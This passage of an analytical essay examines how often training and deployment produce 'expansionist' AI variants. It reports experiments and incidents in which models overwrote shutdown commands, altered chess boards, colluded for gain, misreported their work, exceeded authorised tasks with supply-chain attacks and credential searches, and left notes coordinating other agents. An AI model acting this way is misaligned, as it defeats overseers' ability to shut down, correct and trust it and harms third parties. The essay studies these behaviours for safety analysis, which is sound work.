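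*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes several proxies for power-seeking. In one experiment, models working through a series of maths problems received a request midway to shut themselves down, and sometimes overwrote the shutdown command even when explicitly instructed not to. In another, agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong program, and occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when the experimenters had told them they could not win by normal play.

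Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether 13 models would resist shutdown, running more than 100,000 trials. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that resisted, and that resistance rates reached 97 per cent in trials where models were told not to interfere.

That figure is a share of trials, but the selection argument depends on the share of variants that have the trait. If one model resisted in 97 per cent of trials and the other 12 never did, the average over the 13 models would be about 7 per cent, and only one variant in 13 would have the trait. The 13 are also finished products that a few companies had already judged fit to release.

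Researchers disagree about what models' resistance to shutdown means. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes Rajamanoharan and Nanda's argument that it may come from conflicting instructions. A model told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown can't do both, and it may just give the task priority. The paper instead tests whether a model's judgments are consistent. The model decides whether new software should replace old software, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. If it invents switching costs as the old system but dismisses the same costs as the new one, the difference suggests a bias towards self-preservation. This test removes the conflict over an unfinished task, but the decision is still hypothetical.

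According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that language models' questionnaire answers expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide the training. Larger models' answers also expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals. The 2026 paper warns that choosing to stay on in a made-up scenario does not show that a model has a motive to survive.

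An agent that stays on to finish its maths problems hasn't acquired anything, and one that cheats at chess has gained only a better position. A direct test of expansion might give agents a task that needs ten hours of computing time, let them request up to a hundred, and record how much they take. Researchers could then repeat the test on models that differ only in training method or seed to estimate how often each method produces the trait. The setting would still be artificial, but the test would measure the behaviour that the selection argument is about.

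### What developers change when they fine-tune

Laboratory experiments show what a chosen recipe does. The models on Hugging Face show which changes developers actually make, though only in outline. Someone who uploads a modified model can label it with the name of the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues collected these labels and joined each model to its parent, which gave family trees that in some cases were nearly 40 generations deep. They then compared the traits that parent and child listed. Besides the narrowing from many languages to English, they found three other trends:

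- **Licences** changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent-child pairs. They drifted from restrictive commercial licences, such as those for the Gemma and Llama models, towards permissive ones and towards ones that require later versions to stay open. Some of these changes may have broken the original terms.
- **Tasks** changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of the changes followed a single order, roughly from basic processing of text or speech through translation and text generation to classification.
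- **Documentation** shrank to about half its length from parent to child, and about 30 per cent of derived models had text that a tool had generated automatically.

Laufer and colleagues attribute the drift to market pressure and developers' habits. Their rates of change are close to transmission probabilities for AI models. If licences changed at a constant rate and never changed back, about 44 per cent of lines would still have the original licence after five generations.

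But these labels don't describe a model's dispositions, which may change at quite a different rate from its licence. Other experiments suggest that dispositions can pass from model to model but don't always last. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues in which misalignment spread through distillation, the training of one model on another's output. But 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment in GPT-4o. Good behaviour doesn't always survive further training either. Rim and colleagues, whom Schreiber and Goldstein also cite, found that harmless fine-tuning alone raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5 per cent in models of the standard design.

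Upload counts are also a poor measure of how much models are used. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most models derived directly from it, but the most downloaded model was a filter that detects explicit images. The family trees omit closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and any derived model whose uploader did not name its parent.

### From experiments to frequencies

How often expansionist variants arise depends both on what each training recipe produces and on how often developers use it. With q for the share of training runs that use a recipe, and p for the probability that the recipe yields an expansionist variant, the overall frequency is

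u = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

with one term for each recipe. The experiments on bad advice estimate something like p, but for misalignment in general, and for recipes that researchers chose because they expected trouble. The family trees give some idea of which changes are common, but they don't record whether the training data were harmful.

The missing values of q matter a great deal. Training on insecure code produced significant misalignment in 28 per cent of Schreiber and Goldstein's combinations of model and seed. If one in ten fine-tuning runs used data that harmful, those runs alone would make nearly 3 per cent of fine-tuned models misaligned. If one in a thousand did, the figure would be about 0.03 per cent. These experiments give no reason to favour one value over the other.

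Fine-tuning can very plausibly produce expansionist variants, since quite ordinary methods have produced models that talk about domination or that sabotage oversight. Where there are many fine-tuned variants, that possibility may be enough for the selection argument. How often such variants arise still matters in pretraining, where there are few independent trials.

A few runs without an expansionist variant would not establish how often training produces one. Even with a perfect test, ruling out a rate of one in twenty with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 independent runs with no expansionist variants, and ruling out one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Runs that start from the same model provide less evidence, because that model influences all of them. Nobody is likely to pretrain one of the largest models 59 times, so forecasters will have to rely on smaller models, which insecure code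 affected least in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments.

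## Which differences persist in deployed systems

After a developer releases a model, thousands of copies with the same weights may run at once. They don't all behave alike, because customers give them different instructions and tools, some copies can read notes from earlier work, and language models usually pick their words partly at random. Many of these differences disappear when the task ends, and selection can accumulate only the ones that pass to later systems.

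In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw how differently copies of the same model can behave. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, the agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, while in the other 34 it took no such action.

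### Two copies of one model

Suppose a firm asks two copies of a model to analyse a month of sales data and gives each copy four rented processors. The copies have identical weights, instructions and tools. One happens to notice that it can rent more processors, takes forty and finishes early. The other uses only the original four. Whether next month's agent takes forty depends on what the firm reuses from these runs.

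| What the firm reuses | What reaches the next agent |
| --- | --- |
| The weights | The tendency that both copies already had |
| The instructions | Nothing new, unless somebody rewrites them after seeing the result |
| Saved memory | A note that renting forty processors worked |
| Transcripts, as training data | Possibly a stronger tendency, in every copy of the new model |

If a developer prefers the faster copy of a model but then copies only its weights, the preference makes no difference, because the slower copy has the same weights. Training on transcripts spreads a behavior more slowly than sharing a note does, but it can spread it much more widely. If one run in ten takes extra processors and the developer trains the next model on the fastest tenth of runs, nearly all the training examples may show an agent taking them.

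Memory can have a large effect within days. Suppose agents take extra processors in 10 per cent of runs without a note in memory and 50 per cent with one, and every agent that takes extra processors leaves a note. Each morning the firm starts 1,000 new agents and gives each one the memory of an agent from the day before. The firm is twice as likely to choose an agent that took extra processors, because those agents finished more work. The share that takes extra processors then rises from 10 per cent on the first day to 38 per cent on the fifth and 49 per cent on the tenth.

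If the firm wipes all memories every night, the share stays at 10 per cent however strongly the firm favours the fast agents. If it keeps the memories but chooses among them at random, the share rises more slowly than it does with selection, but still reaches about 35 per cent by the tenth day because notes pile up and nobody deletes them.

Something similar happened in AISI's tests, where one agent left messages on a public website offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used these. The nine runs therefore aren't independent trials, and AISI traces most of the unauthorised actions to one agent's sustained activity.

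### Agents that change as they work

Some developers design agents to improve themselves during use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four things such an agent can change: its weights, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it divides a job into).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, spent three rounds on software repairs and wrote down strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful programs. Its refusal rate was 99.4 per cent without the strategies in view and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9 per cent.

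The baseline agent had no notes, so part of the fall may come from putting any long technical text before a request. The weights never changed, so a firm could presumably undo the damage by deleting the strategies, but giving them to other agents would spread the damage.

A single event can create a lasting difference. In another experiment, a customer-service agent went through 100 simulated conversations, and its behaviour stayed stable until its safety collapsed at about the sixtieth. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to earn ratings. A copy that never met that customer might have carried on as before. (Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each checkpoint, so the size of the change is uncertain.)

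Changes to the weights were more gradual. Models that trained themselves on tasks they generated gave fewer safe answers as training continued, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. Every copy of a model trained this way would inherit its lower rate of safe answers.

In the workflow experiment, software redesigned an agent's workflow over 20 rounds, selecting for higher coding scores and not for harmful behaviour. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests nevertheless fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. In the new workflow, the model wrote three answers and then combined them or chose among them. This step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was sometimes also the most harmful.

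These experiments show that agents can become less safe during use and that some of the changes can pass to other agents. The experiments didn't measure whether agents acquire resources, and the customer-service agent was giving away its owner's money.

### Learning to spend less, and learning to collude

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring resource use. Its agents solved maths problems and could use a coding tool. They lost 0.7 units for each attempt with the tool and 0.2 for each attempt without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers gave the agents up to five rounds of experience on easy problems and tested them on hard ones.

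Han and colleagues had trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool when appropriate. One learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and the other from a score for each answer.

| Model | Tool use, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on pairs | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
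| Qwen3-4B, trained on scores | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

All four models drifted towards using fewer resources. On an easy problem, using the tool is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points (0.5 divided by 1.2). On a hard problem, 10 points is enough. The agents seem to have learned to use fewer resources on easy problems, where this was sensible, and carried the habit over to problems where it led to fewer correct answers. Agents that had seen only hard problems might well have drifted towards using more resources.

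In a second experiment, agents could gain resources by breaking the rules. Eight agents each started with one unit of capital and chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent; otherwise, it shrank by 20 per cent. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Han and colleagues had trained two versions of the model against colluding. When success required four colluders, these versions colluded 57.1 and 35.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for the model without this training.

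The effect of the training didn't last long. Over three rounds in which every agent saw what the others had done and earned, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough to succeed. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. In one game with trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight.

Here the frequency of a trait affects its fitness. Colluding in a single round is worthwhile, on average, if success is more likely than failure. Suppose collusion succeeds when at least four of eight agents join, and each agent decides independently. If each of the other seven colludes 57.1 per cent of the time, an agent that joins succeeds about 87 per cent of the time. If each colludes 35.7 per cent of the time, it succeeds only about 48 per cent of the time, and staying out is slightly better. A rare variant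 may therefore never spread, whereas under the constant advantage in the earlier odds formula it would just take longer. Critics who ask how common expansionist systems are at the start therefore have a stronger case when such systems need partners.

Han and colleagues conclude that alignment is fragile, but their third experiment is more encouraging. Agents negotiated over a number that some had to push up and others down. An untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini abandoned their assigned side more often as the rounds went by, while agents trained to keep to their roles consistently kept to them. In all three experiments, what the agents learned was stored in a text history, so a new agent that doesn't receive the history starts without what they learned.

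### Measured differences between models

Differences between models carry over to deployment more easily, because every copy of a model has them from the start. In AISI's 122 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21 per cent of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent (one run in 35). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so customers do not get these models in this form. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, although some agents went beyond what was permitted even with a correct prompt. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how agents could use the internet.

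AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing reached a real target. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The rates in the table's first row are from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5's zero comes from a smaller set of tests, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The second row comes from OpenAI's own test of whether models facing hard or impossible tasks go beyond their permitted targets.

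| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI: runs with a completed, unauthorised attack | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: cases outside the permitted targets | – | 48% | 0% |

The two tests rank GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a further simulation in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 times for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

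Skill may explain part of the disagreement. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, and Astra is much better at completing them. In a separate test of hacking ability, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol failed every time. OpenAI also designed its test around lessons from an earlier incident, and Astra's developers may have worked on exactly those failures. Or Astra may be more restrained than Sol in some situations and less so in others. In that case, the question of how expansionist a model is has no single answer, much as Gallow found that a claim about resource-seeking requires deciding how to weight situations.

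AISI's simulation also has a weakness, because a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits explicitly.

Creating fake identities and trying to gain a foothold in other people's software go well beyond what these tasks required, so this behaviour fits the definition of an expansionist variant better than anything Shao or Han and their colleagues measured. However, AISI concludes that the agents in the July incident were trying to complete their assigned task, and there is no sign that they were seeking resources for later use. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI said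 in December 2025 that it had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, and that models struggled to obtain and keep new computing resources.

Severe cases also seem rare outside such tests. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, all from cybersecurity evaluations, and no others as serious. It did not cover AISI's runs. Most tasks probably give a model little reason to exceed its permitted limits, so good behavior on them is weak evidence about what it would do on a task that gives it such a reason.

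### A model that OpenAI held back

Developers can remove a variant before any customer uses it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

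This supports Boudry and Friederich's view that breeders can reject what they don't want, even when competitors are close behind. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the same tests also found the model less "lazy" when tasks became difficult, and that OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its limits. Customers want persistence, so if overreach tends to come with it, developers will keep producing models that overreach.

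The filter also depends on which test a developer uses. GPT-6 Astra went on sale despite its high rate in AISI's simulations, with safeguards meant to block such attacks. Whatever tendency AISI measured is presumably still in the weights, so the safeguards have to keep working for as long as the model is in use.

OpenAI says that models like Astra must now also pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. This earlier filter could matter more for later generations than a decision about release, because a model that staff use internally can help build its successors.

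By December, AISI had tested another model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, with its safeguards off. The test measured skill, not whether the model stays within its authorised task. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 by training GPT-6.1 further, GPT-6.2 could have inherited the habit of overreaching directly. If OpenAI started again from an earlier model, the habit could still have returned because the training method was similar, and shelving GPT-6.1 would not have prevented that.

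### What survives when a model is retired

AI companies routinely retire old models and move their customers to newer ones. Traits specific to the old weights then disappear, unless the developer built the new model from those weights or trained it on the old model's output. But customers often keep their instructions and saved notes, which can remain in use through several model changes. In the sales example, the note about forty processors would still be available to a new model.

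Whether an agent acts on a harmful note depends on the model it is built on. Shao and colleagues gave seven models the same invented histories, in which a practice that harmed users or the business had earned good feedback. No model acted unsafely without the histories, but with them the rate of unsafe actions averaged 71.8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least. A harmful note can therefore spread among agents built on one model and stop spreading when the firm switches to another.

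### Many copies of a few models

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it said that everyone on four paid ChatGPT plans and developers on three platforms would have the model within days. One set of weights can therefore reach a large part of the market almost at once, which can be either reassuring or alarming.

Suppose a million agents are running, and each independently trained model has a 2 per cent chance of being expansionist. If the agents are divided equally among 1,000 models, about 20 of the models will be expansionist, and they will run about 2 per cent of the agents. If the agents are divided equally among three models, there is a 94 per cent chance that none are expansionist and a 6 per cent chance that at least a third are, from the first day.

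The expected share of expansionist models is 2 per cent whether there are 1,000 models or three. Among 1,000 models, some are almost certainly expansionist, so the argument depends on whether they outcompete the rest. Among three, there is usually no expansionist model for selection to favour, but if there is one, the trait is common before any competition. With so few models, how often training produces the trait matters directly, because a single training run can determine whether a third of the market has it.

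I think concentration helps on balance as long as the companies that run the models can see what the models do and replace them quickly. If a million agents each do ten tasks a day, an event that happens once in a million tasks will happen about ten times a day, so a company that monitors its agents has many chances to notice it. The company can then change the model for everyone, but it can't change open weights that people have already downloaded, or a note that one of its agents has left on somebody else's website.
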